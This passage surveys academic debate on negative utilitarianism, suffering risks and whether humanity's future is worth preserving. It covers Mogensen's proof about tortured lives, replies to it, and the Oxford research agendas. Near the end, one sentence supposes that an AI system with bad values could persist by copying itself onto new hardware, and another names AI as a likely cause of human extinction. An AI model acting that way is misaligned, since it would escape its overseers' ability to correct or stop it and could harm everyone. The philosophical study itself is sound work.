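Traditional and negative utilitarianism each permit some killing that the other forbids. Suppose that humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that the only alternative is to kill everyone and replace them with beings who would have 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. The replacement would be right under traditional utilitarianism, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 90 to 900, but wrong under negative utilitarianism, because there would be ten times as much suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this problem for traditional utilitarianism in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since, while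 they continue to cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

A traditional utilitarian could answer that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson replies that a negative utilitarian can say much the same. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and another species might later evolve and settle space. Following Tomasik, Knutsson regards advanced AI as the most likely cause of complete human extinction. But such an AI might spread beyond Earth and create far more sentient beings than it had killed, so a negative utilitarian would have a strong reason not to release it. A traditional utilitarian who was confident that the AI would fill space with happiness might have a reason to release it. Knutsson doesn't try to settle which theory is more likely to recommend killing everyone in real life, but he argues that critics of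 negative utilitarianism haven't settled it either.

Some utilitarians say that people get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating the consequences of each act, so a person with good habits would never consider killing everyone. Both theories can use this defense, but Knutsson thinks it fails for both. He argues that the act could still be right by the theory's own standard, and that if calculation is ever appropriate, it is appropriate when the stakes are this high.

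Knutsson also claims that killing everyone to prevent suffering would be less objectionable than killing everyone to create happiness. We accept some killing that prevents harm, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting an attacker, but we don't accept killing people to make room for happier ones. These examples give his claim limited support, because the animal is better off dead and the attacker is responsible for the danger, while most people killed to prevent suffering would be neither in agony nor dangerous. He also gives no weight to positive well-being because he thinks it doesn't exist. He says he has never noticed an experience of his own that was better than neutral, and that he feels mainly relief after major accomplishments. People who think they have felt joy are unlikely to agree, and Knutsson accepts that the dispute may come down to basic judgments that neither side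 can argue for further.

His comparison works best for deliberate killing. The two theories can still differ about an extinction that nobody causes and after which nobody replaces us, and therefore about whether humanity's survival is worth protecting.

Negative utilitarians do not usually conclude that they should work toward extinction, because they think it more important to prevent futures in which someone deliberately creates as much suffering as possible. Zershaaneh Qureshi gives this explanation in a podcast interview with Mogensen for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization close to effective altruism. Suppose an ordinary future contains one unit of suffering and a deliberately cruel one contains a million. Reducing the chance of the cruel future by one in ten thousand prevents 100 units in expectation, a hundred times as much as ending an ordinary future would. This explains why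 a negative utilitarian might work on s-risks, but it does not show that they should regret extinction, which would also prevent the cruel future. Knutsson rejects violence, but thinks it is fine to argue that people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

Other philosophers have revised the theory to avoid the problem. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) bases negative utilitarianism on the frustration of needs instead of on suffering, so that it does not require us to end all sentient life.

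Knutsson's paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, but he began it while working at the Foundational Research Institute, so it belongs to the community that originated the idea of s-risks. He cites Tomasik on astronomical suffering but does not use the term "s-risk".

### Crisp's asteroid

Roger Crisp, a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, brought the question of natural extinction to a general audience in *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), an essay for the *New Statesman*. He imagines that a huge asteroid is about to end all life on Earth and that you could deflect it. Unlike most people, he thinks it is not obvious that you should, because survival would bring an enormous amount of suffering along with the good.

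To compare the two, Crisp borrows a test from C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher of the mid-twentieth century. You judge an outcome by imagining that you will live through all the experiences in it. If God offered Crisp the chance to live through every pain and pleasure that would ever occur if the asteroid missed, he would not be eager to accept.

He then considers a smaller case, in which you can either cease to exist immediately or go through an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by a period of pleasure and other goods. Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for that hour. If so, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. He suggests that we may resist this conclusion because we fail to grasp how bad agony is. Jacobo Timerman, whom the Argentine authorities tortured, found it impossible to convey the pain. The writer Harriet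 Martineau, who had a painful tumor, could not recall her pains once they had stopped.

Lewis's test treats everyone's experiences as if they belonged to one person. Nobody will live through all the torture in the world's future, and most people will live through none of it. Someone might refuse God's offer out of dread and still think the world worth saving. People would also give different answers from one another, since some would accept an hour of torture in return for centuries of happiness. And if we cannot remember or imagine agony accurately, we should be less confident both that happiness can outweigh it and that it cannot.

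Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that philosophers should study the question more. He takes an estimate of 10¹⁵ future people from Greaves and William MacAskill of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, but doesn't mention s-risks. His argument about torture doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, because one hour of torture would be enough.

### The premises of Mogensen's argument

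Mogensen cites Crisp's essay but considers suffering and happiness in different people's lives. He describes a population by how many people have each level of lifetime welfare, where a life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. In his notation, *m*[*L*] is a population of *m* people at level *L*, and a plus sign combines two populations. *X* ≽ *Y* means *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means *X* is better.

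LTNU says that there is an extremely low level of welfare, which Mogensen labels "tortured", such that

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [tortured]

for every population *X* and every population *Y* of people whose lives are worth living. If we could add a trillion blissful lives to the world but one tortured life would come with them, it would be better to add nobody.

He derives this from five premises. In the table, a "lousy" life is one that is almost, but not quite, worth living.

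| Premise | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | We can rank any two populations, at least as equally good | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* |
| Transitivity | If one population is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* |
| Separability | Adding the same unaffected people to both sides never changes a ranking | *X* ≽ *Y* if and only if *X* + *Z* ≽ *Y* + *Z* |
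| CON-RRC | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives | For some *m* and every *n*, *n*[lousy] ≻ *m*[tortured] |
| Always outweighable (AO) | If enough bad lives come with them, adding good lives makes things worse | For every *X*, every *Y* of good lives and every negative level, there is an *n* such that *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n*[bad] |

CON-RRC is the contrary of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion (RRC), a mirror image of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In the philosopher Tim Mulgan's formulation, the RRC says that a large enough population of people whose lives are almost worth living is worse than a population of ten billion people who live long lives of unbroken agony. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen describes such a mildly bad life as one spent in a stupor, in which nothing good or bad ever happens except for an occasional irritating buzz.

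The total view implies the RRC. If each tortured life has a welfare of −1,000,000 and each lousy life −1, ten billion tortured lives add up to −10¹⁶, so slightly more than 10¹⁶ lousy lives are worse. Many people find this unbelievable and so accept CON-RRC.

The idea that many small harms cannot add up to torture also comes up in debates about negative utilitarianism. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that minimizing total suffering can favor an outcome with more torture if the alternative contains enough pinpricks. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out in its *Reply to Gustafsson* that many lexical versions of negative utilitarianism, on which torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, avoid this objection. Gustafsson gives a separate counterexample to those versions.

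AO is also natural to believe. People who say that factory farming makes human survival undesirable seem to assume it, because they think that enough miserable animals can outweigh human lives, however good those lives are.

### The proof

The proof first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose this is false. By completeness, there must then be some number of lousy lives that one tortured life is at least as good as. Say that the number is 1,000. We can then reason as follows:

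1. One tortured life is at least as good as 1,000 lousy ones: [tortured] ≽ 1,000[lousy].
2. Add a tortured life to both sides. By separability, 2[tortured] ≽ 1,000[lousy] + [tortured].
3. Go back to step 1 and add 1,000 lousy lives to both sides instead. By separability, 1,000[lousy] + [tortured] ≽ 2,000[lousy].
4. By transitivity, steps 2 and 3 give 2[tortured] ≽ 2,000[lousy].

Repeating the procedure shows that three tortured lives are at least as good as 3,000 lousy ones, and eventually that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones. But suppose that, according to CON-RRC, ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy lives. This is a contradiction, and we would have reached one whatever number we had used instead of 1,000. A single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of lousy lives. Mogensen calls this stronger claim CON-RRC*.

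The rest of the proof brings in the good lives. Let *X* be the people who will exist in any case, and let *Y* be a trillion people with blissful lives. AO says that some number of lousy lives would outweigh *Y*. If that number is 10²⁰, then

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + 10²⁰[lousy].

By CON-RRC*, one tortured life is worse than those 10²⁰ lousy lives. Separability allows us to add *X* and *Y* to both sides of this comparison:

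*X* + *Y* + 10²⁰[lousy] ≻ *X* + *Y* + [tortured].

By transitivity, *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [tortured], which is LTNU. The same reasoning works however many blissful people *Y* contains and however happy they are, because under AO, some number of lousy lives is always large enough.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects LTNU must reject at least one premise. Mogensen wants to find out what accepting LTNU would commit us to and what we would have to give up to reject it. He does not claim that we should accept it.

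### Does LTNU favor extinction?

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with LTNU is that it seems to make extinction desirable. If people continue to exist, someone will almost certainly live a tortured life, and under LTNU no number of happy lives could compensate for it.

Mogensen describes two ways to soften this conclusion. A supporter of LTNU could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it, though Qureshi suggested in the interview that this might be arbitrary. A supporter could also point out that LTNU only ranks populations and does not determine what we should do, so there might be other strong reasons to preserve humanity. Mogensen expects that many people will still find LTNU's implications for extinction unacceptable.

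Magnus Vinding replied to the working paper in 2022, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. He argues that LTNU need not favor extinction, even as a ranking of outcomes. Under LTNU, good lives can't make up for tortured ones, but the view doesn't compare tortured lives with other bad things, such as murder or the violation of rights. Someone could therefore accept LTNU and still think that killing everyone would be worse than letting some tortured lives occur. This reply works if there will be few tortured lives. If there will be trillions, eight billion murders would outweigh them only if each murder were far worse than a tortured life, or if murder were bad in a way that no number of tortured lives could match.

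Vinding also gives empirical reasons, some of them from Knutsson. Humanity might reduce the suffering of wild animals, or even abolish suffering. If all sentient life on Earth died out, it might evolve again and go through hundreds of millions of years of suffering. LTNU would favor survival if we expected humanity to prevent more tortured lives than it caused.

Finally, Vinding questions whether extinction would be bad. If everyone chose not to have children, humanity could die out without any killing, and there would be fewer deaths overall than if it continued. Our conviction that extinction is terrible may come from what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved tendency to favor continued existence almost no matter what. Vinding therefore objects to Mogensen repeatedly calling LTNU's implications "disturbing". He thinks the implications of rejecting LTNU may be more disturbing.

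The two also disagree about a thought experiment that might support LTNU directly. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, the happiness of an ideal city depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave. Many readers sympathize with those who leave, which might suggest that no amount of happiness can make up for the child's suffering. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong of using an innocent child for other people's benefit. Leaving the city does nothing to help her. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city doesn't depend on her suffering, but saving her would destroy the city. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness isn't enough to justify letting her suffer.

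Vinding replies that far worse suffering is possible, so a supporter of LTNU could set the threshold well below the child's life. Destroying a city might also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the value of happy lives. He suggests imagining an empty world and asking whether it would be better to create both the happy people and the sufferer, or nobody. This is a fairer test, because LTNU is about adding lives. But people who have no clear intuition about an empty world will learn little from it.

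### Giving up a structural principle

Mogensen says he cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, although a few philosophers have done so. He finds separability almost as compelling. Without it, the value of having a child could depend on how happy people were in the distant past. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, violates separability in this way. Adding someone with a welfare of 5 raises the average if everyone else is at 3 and lowers it if everyone else is at 7. But giving up separability may make little practical difference. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, many theories that violate separability rank our options nearly the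 same way as some theory that adds up the value of lives.

Completeness is easier to give up. Perhaps some populations are neither better than each other nor exactly equally good. The proof uses completeness only to show that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Without it, CON-RRC still says that some larger number *m* of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. The rest of the proof then leads to a weaker view, which Mogensen calls WLTNU:

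*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *m*[tortured]

On this view, no number of happy lives can make up for *m* tortured ones. If *m* is ten billion, the number in Mulgan's version of the RRC, WLTNU may sound much less alarming than LTNU, but whether it is depends on how many people there will be.

Mogensen cites an estimate by Toby Newberry that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, even on conservative assumptions. For the expected number of tortured lives to stay below ten billion, the chance that any given person lives such a life must be less than

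10¹⁰ ÷ 10²⁸ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a billion billion. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁸, there would be only about a one in ten million chance that even one of them had lived a tortured life. If there has been exactly one and the future had the same rate, we should expect 10¹⁷ tortured lives, ten million times the limit.

This calculation averages over very different possible futures. If humanity stays on Earth, with 10¹⁶ more lives, the limit is one in a million, which is much easier to meet. The figure of 10²⁸ could come mainly from a small chance of an enormous population. If so, the most likely future might contain far fewer than ten billion tortured lives. People might also learn to prevent the worst suffering long before the population became that large. But if the population becomes enormous, even extraordinary success in preventing torture might not satisfy WLTNU.

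Ten billion tortured lives would not necessarily be an s-risk, since their suffering might not vastly exceed all the suffering of humans and animals on Earth so far. Under LTNU, even one tortured life is enough to make a future worse than no future, so someone who accepts LTNU could prefer extinction to a future without astronomical suffering. They would still have a reason to care about scale, because LTNU implies that each additional tortured life makes the outcome worse.

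### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

Anyone who keeps the structural principles must reject one of the other two premises. A person who accepts the RRC can block the proof by rejecting CON-RRC, as defenders of the total view do. Some philosophers don't find the RRC repugnant, and Mogensen suggests that his argument gives others a reason to be more tolerant of it.

One can also reject both the RRC and CON-RRC by saying that ten billion tortured lives are neither better nor worse than a large enough number of lousy ones. This means giving up completeness, and it doesn't help much. By AO, some large number of lousy lives would outweigh the happy lives in *Y*, so *X* alone is better than *X* with *Y* and the lousy lives. If *X* with *Y* and the tortured lives were at least as good as *X* alone, it would also be better than *X* with *Y* and the lousy lives. Separability would then imply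 that the tortured lives were better than the lousy ones, which contradicts the initial assumption. So a future with enough tortured lives is never at least as good as no future, however many blissful people it contains, and the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than such a future.

Other recent work gives independent reasons to doubt CON-RRC. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley considers the corresponding claim about good lives, that some number of excellent lives is not worse than any number of mediocre ones. This claim implies either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations cannot be ranked against each other.

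Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, makes a similar argument about bad lives. He imagines a series that begins with a long life of constant agony. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or contains slightly milder pain, and the last is one second of barely noticeable discomfort. If enough lives of agony are worse than any number of lives like the last one, then at some point in the series, ten billion lives of one kind would not be worse than a single life of the slightly worse kind just before it. Baker finds this implausible because neighboring lives differ so little.

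A supporter of CON-RRC could reply that agony is different in kind from pain that falls just short of it. Baker answers that even if this is true, a life with agony and a life with pain just short of it are too similar for ten billion of the second to be no worse than one of the first.

Baker thinks that rejecting CON-RRC still leaves a problem. Those who reject it may accept that enough lousy lives are worse than any given number of hellish ones, and that enough barely good lives can make up for any number of lousy ones. If they also reject Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, they hold that some number of heavenly lives is better than any number of barely good ones. That fixed number of heavenly lives could then make up for any number of hellish ones. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion and regards it as a reason to reject the views that lead to it. It would mean that a civilization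 with enough heavenly lives could be good on balance no matter how much suffering an s-risk caused. Baker finds that people who keep CON-RRC must choose between a view that pushes them toward favoring extinction and one that implies a weaker version of the elitist conclusion.

### Giving up AO

The remaining option is to say that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of lousy ones. Mogensen's example is lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two numbers. One measures deep goods and evils, such as autonomy and a meaningful life, and the other measures trivial ones. To rank populations, we add up each number separately and compare the deep totals. In the simplest version, the trivial totals matter only if the deep totals are equal.

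Suppose an excellent life scores (10, 0), a tortured life (−100, 0) and a lousy life (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion lousy ones add up to (10, −1,000,000,000,000). That is better than an empty world at (0, 0), because 10 is greater than 0, so AO is false. One tortured life is still worse than any number of lousy lives, so CON-RRC is true. But eleven excellent lives and one tortured life add up to (10, 0), so excellent lives can make up for a tortured one and LTNU is false.

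This theory avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the RRC. But it implies that creating one excellent life would be good even if trillions of people had to live lives that were not worth living. Many people will find that hard to accept, but Mogensen notes that philosophers have rarely discussed AO and may not have settled opinions about it. In the interview, he also argued against AO. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion thinks that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of barely good ones. If enough barely good lives can make up for any number of lousy ones, it is natural to conclude that the excellent lives can too.

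Whether AO is true also affects how good the world is now. Most sentient beings are small animals with short lives. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any one time. A cod may produce more than a million young, nearly all of which die almost immediately. If such lives are slightly bad and AO is true, together they could easily outweigh everything good in human life. If AO is false, the best human lives might outweigh them however many there are.

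The optimistic answer requires the animals' lives to be only slightly bad. That is plausible for a fish that dies before it is fully conscious, but less so for chickens raised for meat. Mogensen relies on the agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who judge that these chickens' lives are worth living, and suggests that if they are wrong, they are probably not far wrong. Knutsson reports Norwood's rating for the chickens as 3 on a scale from −10 to 10, but the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gives them −8. If Shields is right, billions of chickens have lives that are much worse than lousy, and rejecting AO does not show that human happiness outweighs them. Mogensen warned in the interview that we should be suspicious of arguments whose conclusions are so convenient for humans.

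### Mogensen's later view and the term "s-risk"

When asked in the interview whether longtermists should still try to prevent extinction, Mogensen said he suspects extinction would be very bad, but that these arguments should make us less certain of it. He pointed out that humanity might end factory farming, as it largely ended legal slavery, and that an asteroid or a hostile AI would probably kill wild animals along with humans. He also said that digital minds might have a much greater capacity than we do for both well-being and its opposite.

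The *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field, published Mogensen's argument in July 2024 as *The Weight of Suffering*. The abstract refers to suffering "now and in future" but not to s-risks, and the term does not appear in the main text of the working paper either. Mogensen did take up the idea that suffering might decide whether humanity's future is worth having. He also knew some writing from the community where the term originated, since the working paper cites Knutsson on the world destruction argument and Tomasik on wild animals. Other philosophers have begun to cite his article, and PhilArchive's *Citations of: The Weight of Suffering* lists Baker's paper and a 2024 survey by Greaves of ways to define existential catastrophe.

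## 2018 to 2025: global priorities research and the value of humanity's future

Mogensen's argument for LTNU concerns which futures would be worse than extinction. How hard we should try to prevent extinction also depends on how likely such futures are. To calculate the expected value of humanity's future, we multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, a terrible one −1,000, and extinction 0. If humanity's survival carries a 5 percent chance of the terrible future and a 95 percent chance of the good one, its expected value is 95 − 50 = 45 units, and preventing extinction does good in expectation. If the chance of the terrible future is 10 percent, the expected value is 90 − 100 = −10 units. Preventing extinction then does harm in expectation, even though the good future is nine times as likely as the terrible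 one. The expected value is zero when the chance of the terrible future is one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. If we can say only that it lies between 1 and 20 percent, survival is worth between 89 and −120 units, and we don't know whether preventing extinction is good or bad. Making the terrible future less likely is good throughout this range, because each percentage point of probability shifted from the terrible future to the good one adds 11 units. But finding a way to shift it may be much harder than preventing a pandemic.

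### An open question in Oxford

The usual longtermist case for preventing extinction assumes that humanity's future would be good overall. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) pointed this out to the philosophers and economists they hoped to work with. The institute, which was part of Oxford University, studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Its researchers thought it important to consider whether the future's expected value is positive, and how large it is, before comparing ways of preventing extinction.

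They put a similar question to economists. In cost-benefit analysis, the "value of a statistical life" is how much it is worth spending to prevent one expected death. Some economists who study catastrophes have extended the idea to a "value of a statistical civilisation", the cost of humanity dying out early. Greaves and colleagues asked whether this value is positive or negative, as well as how large it is. If it were negative, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would count humanity's early extinction as a benefit.

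They also asked whether longtermists should care more about avoiding the worst futures than about securing the best ones. The worst futures might be more bad than the best are good, they might receive less attention, or they might deserve extra weight for moral reasons. The only published academic work they cited on this question was the philosopher Thomas Hurka's 2010 article on asymmetries in value. They listed three essays under "existing informal discussion": Althaus and Gloor's, another by Gloor, and Tomasik's on astronomical suffering.

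That label also covered optimists. The same list includes West's and Shulman's optimistic posts and an essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz arguing that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. In 2020, then, both sides were mostly arguing outside academic journals. Sotala and Gloor's article, published in a journal almost three years earlier, was an exception, but it is not among the readings for this part of the agenda. The institute had taken up the idea that the future might be bad on balance and knew the essays from the community where the idea originated, but it did not yet treat them as academic literature.

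### Would people stop in time?

One possible reason to prevent extinction, even if we don't know whether the future will be good, is that survivors who find that things are going badly could still choose extinction later. Economists call this kind of benefit option value. In the example with a 10 percent chance of the terrible future, suppose that people would stop half of the terrible futures before they did much harm. The expected loss would fall from 100 units to 50, and survival would be worth 40 units instead of −10.

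Greaves and colleagues asked how likely future decision-makers are to use their power in ways that would make us willing to leave decisions to them. In many s-risk scenarios, people who wanted to stop the suffering would no longer be in control.

In *A good exit*, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Handfield, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, gives another reason to doubt that people would stop in time. Handfield starts from the fact that humanity will die out eventually, because the universe will not support life forever. The alternative to extinction now is therefore extinction later, and whenever it comes, some generation will be the last.

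Being the last generation is bad for its members partly because much of what people do depends on others continuing it. A scientist hopes that later scientists will build on her results, and people who fight for just institutions hope that these will last. Handfield divides the well-being of generation *i*, in a history with *n* generations, into two parts:

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ stands for private goods, which people produce and enjoy within their own generation, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for shared goods, which they get when later generations carry on their projects. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 40 and would gain another 20 if one more generation followed, and that the next generation would live in misery, at −60. Having children would raise the present generation from 40 to 60, but the children's lives would be so wretched that, impartially, it would have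 been better if they had never existed.

Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face this conflict if it lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth. Settlers around similar stars will eventually meet the same fate, and later still the universe will run out of usable energy. He does not regard climate change or the danger of nuclear war as a reason to die out now, because even if the next ten or twenty generations suffered hardship, later ones might flourish.

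Even in a hostile universe, a civilization that saw the end coming could avoid misery by having fewer and fewer children, so that the last people could live comfortably on what was left. But people would have to agree to stop while life was still good, and Handfield expects them to be reluctant. Those with the power to end humanity's history would also lose the most by ending it, so they might fail to see that the time had come. If he is right, option value is a weaker reason for survival than it first appears.

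Handfield reaches his conclusion even though he deliberately assumes that adding people with good lives makes the world better. He does think philosophers should take more pessimistic moral theories more seriously. He came to the question through James Lenman's and Samuel Scheffler's philosophical work on extinction, and he cites nothing on s-risks. The miserable last generations he describes might be quite small, so their suffering need not be astronomical.

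### What it means for survival to be good

In his 2023 report on human survival, Mogensen says we should compare two worlds with the same past, one in which humanity dies out by some date and one in which it survives beyond that date. This differs from asking whether human history as a whole has been worth it. If the past were worth −500 units and the future 100, history would be bad on balance, but it would still be better to have the future than not.

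This comparison counts all beings that matter morally, including animals and any digital minds, so human extinction need not have the value of 0 it had in the simple example above. An engineered pandemic that killed every human, for instance, would be unlikely to spread to distantly related species. If the animals' future without us would be worth −200 units, a future with us worth −10 in total would be better. If the animals' future would be worth 200 units, a future with us worth 45 in total would be worse than extinction.

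Humanity has reduced the number of wild animals. Mogensen cites research showing that populations of land vertebrates have shrunk by an average of 28 percent in forty years. On the total view, this counts in favor of human survival if the missing animals would have had bad lives, and against it if their lives would have been good. He adds that animals might need humans, because in a billion years or so, as the Sun grows brighter, perhaps only a technological civilization could save life on Earth.

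The range of possible outcomes is also wider if humanity survives. Suffering on Earth will end within one to two billion years without us, when the oceans boil away. Humans could spread it much farther, make it last much longer and perhaps make it more severe. Mogensen cites Althaus and Gloor's essay for this point, which brings the central concern of the community where the idea of suffering risks originated into a general study of whether humanity should survive.

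### Bad futures without severe suffering

A future can also be bad on balance without containing much suffering. Mogensen works through several moral theories on which this could happen.

| Moral theory | What could count against humanity's survival | Does this require suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarianism | Bad lives, which count for more than equally good ones | Usually |
| Positive critical-level utilitarianism | Lives that are only slightly good | No |
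| Egalitarianism | Inequality between future people | No |
| Perfectionism, if we average achievements | Achievements that fall below those of the past | No |

Critical-level utilitarianism ranks populations by adding up how far each life is above or below some level of welfare *c*:

value = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

If *c* is zero, this is the total view. Some philosophers set *c* above zero to avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Adding lives that are barely worth living then makes the world worse, so no number of them can be better than a population of very happy people.

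The same feature can make a huge and fairly contented civilization bad, even if nobody in it suffers. Mogensen takes an example from Hanson's forecast of an economy of digital workers, many of whom would be copies that exist for a few minutes or hours to do one job. Suppose there are ten billion people with a welfare of 50 and a trillion short-lived copies with a welfare of 1. On the total view, this future is worth 500 billion plus 1,000 billion, or 1.5 trillion. With a critical level of 10, the people contribute 400 billion, but each copy counts as −9, so the total is −8.6 trillion.

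If egalitarians measure the badness of inequality by adding it up across pairs of people, each new generation will tend to add to the total, and extinction would prevent that increase. This conclusion doesn't follow if they use an average measure instead. Egalitarians also usually accept that other goods can outweigh equality.

Perfectionism values excellence in pursuits such as art, science and politics. Handfield and Mogensen use Hurka's idea that later, lesser achievements can spoil a record. Hurka's example is Muhammad Ali, whose career might have been better without his last fights. If humanity's achievements also peak, a long and comfortable decline afterwards could be worse than an earlier end.

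One reply is that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, as a great painting is, and not only for the happiness of future people. The philosopher Johann Frick has defended a view of this kind. Mogensen doubts that it gives us reason to preserve humanity if its future would otherwise be bad. He argues that we have reason to preserve things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity is capable of great evil as well as great art. If its future would contain so much suffering that the total view favored extinction, that would be evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole. Handfield is more willing to grant that we have reason to preserve what we value, but he thinks enough misery would outweigh it.

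Under these theories, whether the future is good on balance is a separate question from s-risks. Someone who accepts a high critical level might consider extinction better than a future with no severe suffering, while someone who holds the total view might accept a future with astronomical suffering.

### When we don't know which theory is right

Mogensen argues that uncertainty between moral theories tends to make the future look worse. On one common approach, we should treat moral theories as we treat possible futures, by multiplying the value that each theory gives an outcome by our confidence in the theory. Suppose we are 80 percent confident in the total view and 20 percent confident in a critical level of 10. We should then act roughly as if the critical level were 2, which is 20 percent of 10. The civilization of people and short-lived copies would then be worth

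0.8 × 1.5 trillion − 0.2 × 8.6 trillion = −0.52 trillion.

We would be 80 percent sure that this future was good but would still have to count it as bad.

Some philosophers think inequality is bad and others think it doesn't matter, but hardly anyone thinks it is good in itself. Similarly, Mogensen knows of no plausible additive theory that sets the critical level below zero. Averaging across such theories can therefore only lower our estimate.

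Average utilitarianism may support the opposite conclusion. If most creatures in the universe have bad lives, the average is below zero, and adding a slightly bad life raises it. But Greaves and Ord have argued that this effect becomes unimportant when the population is large enough. One more life's effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the population grows, while its effect on a sum stays the same. Critical-level theories would then dominate the calculation.

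This depends on how we compare amounts of value across theories. Some philosophers propose rescaling the theories so that each has the same spread of values over the options we are choosing between. Under that rule, no theory can dominate merely because the population is large, and Mogensen concludes that average and critical-level utilitarianism might cancel each other out. Another reason for caution is that the calculation covers only theories philosophers have already worked out. If they have spent more effort describing what could be bad about the future than what could be good, the result will reflect that.

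Mogensen shortened the report into a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The chapter's title is the question of whether a world without us would be worse, and its material comes from the part of the report about population axiology. The report cites Althaus and Gloor in a different part, about decisions under uncertainty, which also includes a reply to Richard Pettigrew, who argues that risk-averse people should prefer extinction.

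### The agenda in 2024

The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) keeps the question about the best and worst futures but makes it more precise. It now separates moral reasons for giving bad outcomes more weight from factual ones, such as the possibility that the worst plausible futures are worse than the best are good. It still cites Hurka's article, along with several newer papers, some by the institute's own philosophers.

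The agenda has a separate entry, "large-scale future suffering", on whether reducing such suffering should be a priority. It appears under trajectory changes, which are ways to improve the future assuming humanity survives. Researchers would have to compare this work with other trajectory changes and with preventing extinction. The entry cites Tomasik, Saad and Bradley, and Dung. Another entry, on preventing the mistreatment of large populations of digital minds, cites Sotala and Gloor's article. In that entry, the Global Priorities Institute warns that people might treat conscious AI systems as they now treat computers or video game characters, and that even if people mistreated only a small share of these systems, the abuse could be enormous.

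Neither entry uses the term "s-risk". But the institute no longer marks works as informal, so writing from the community that originated the idea is listed alongside journal articles. The agenda also cites an essay by Althaus and Tobias Baumann in a question about whether cruel people could misuse knowledge of which systems are sentient. Authors close to the originating community thus took up the idea and gave some credit to the people who developed it, but preferred their own terms.

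Some of the agenda's other questions could help prevent suffering, though they don't mention it as a risk. One, which cites Pearce, is why animals have bad feelings at all, rather than only different degrees of good ones. Another is whether AI could create the kind of lasting state that DiGiovanni described, since an AI system with bad values could survive by copying itself onto new hardware.

The Global Priorities Institute also asks how the risk of extinction will change over time, citing Ord and Thorstad. This affects how much is at stake in surviving the present century. In the simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then

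*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

The future is worth 5*v* if *r* is one in six and 999*v* if *r* is one in a thousand. Longtermists who expect humanity to become much safer therefore have more reason to prevent extinction now, as long as *v* is positive. If *v* is negative, lowering *r* from one in six to one in a thousand makes survival about 200 times worse. The model doesn't determine the sign of *v*, and because it gives every century the same value, it cannot represent a future that starts well and then turns bad.

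### After the Oxford institutes closed

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, eight months after publishing its new philosophy agenda. At these two institutes, authors adjacent to suffering-risk research had done much of their work on whether humanity's future would be good.

The research continues elsewhere. MacAskill moved to Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, and the Center on Long-Term Risk still publishes research on s-risks. Philosophers can also work on the value of the future in ordinary university departments, as Handfield did at Monash.

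## 2022 to 2025: risk aversion, consent and the chance of a terrible future

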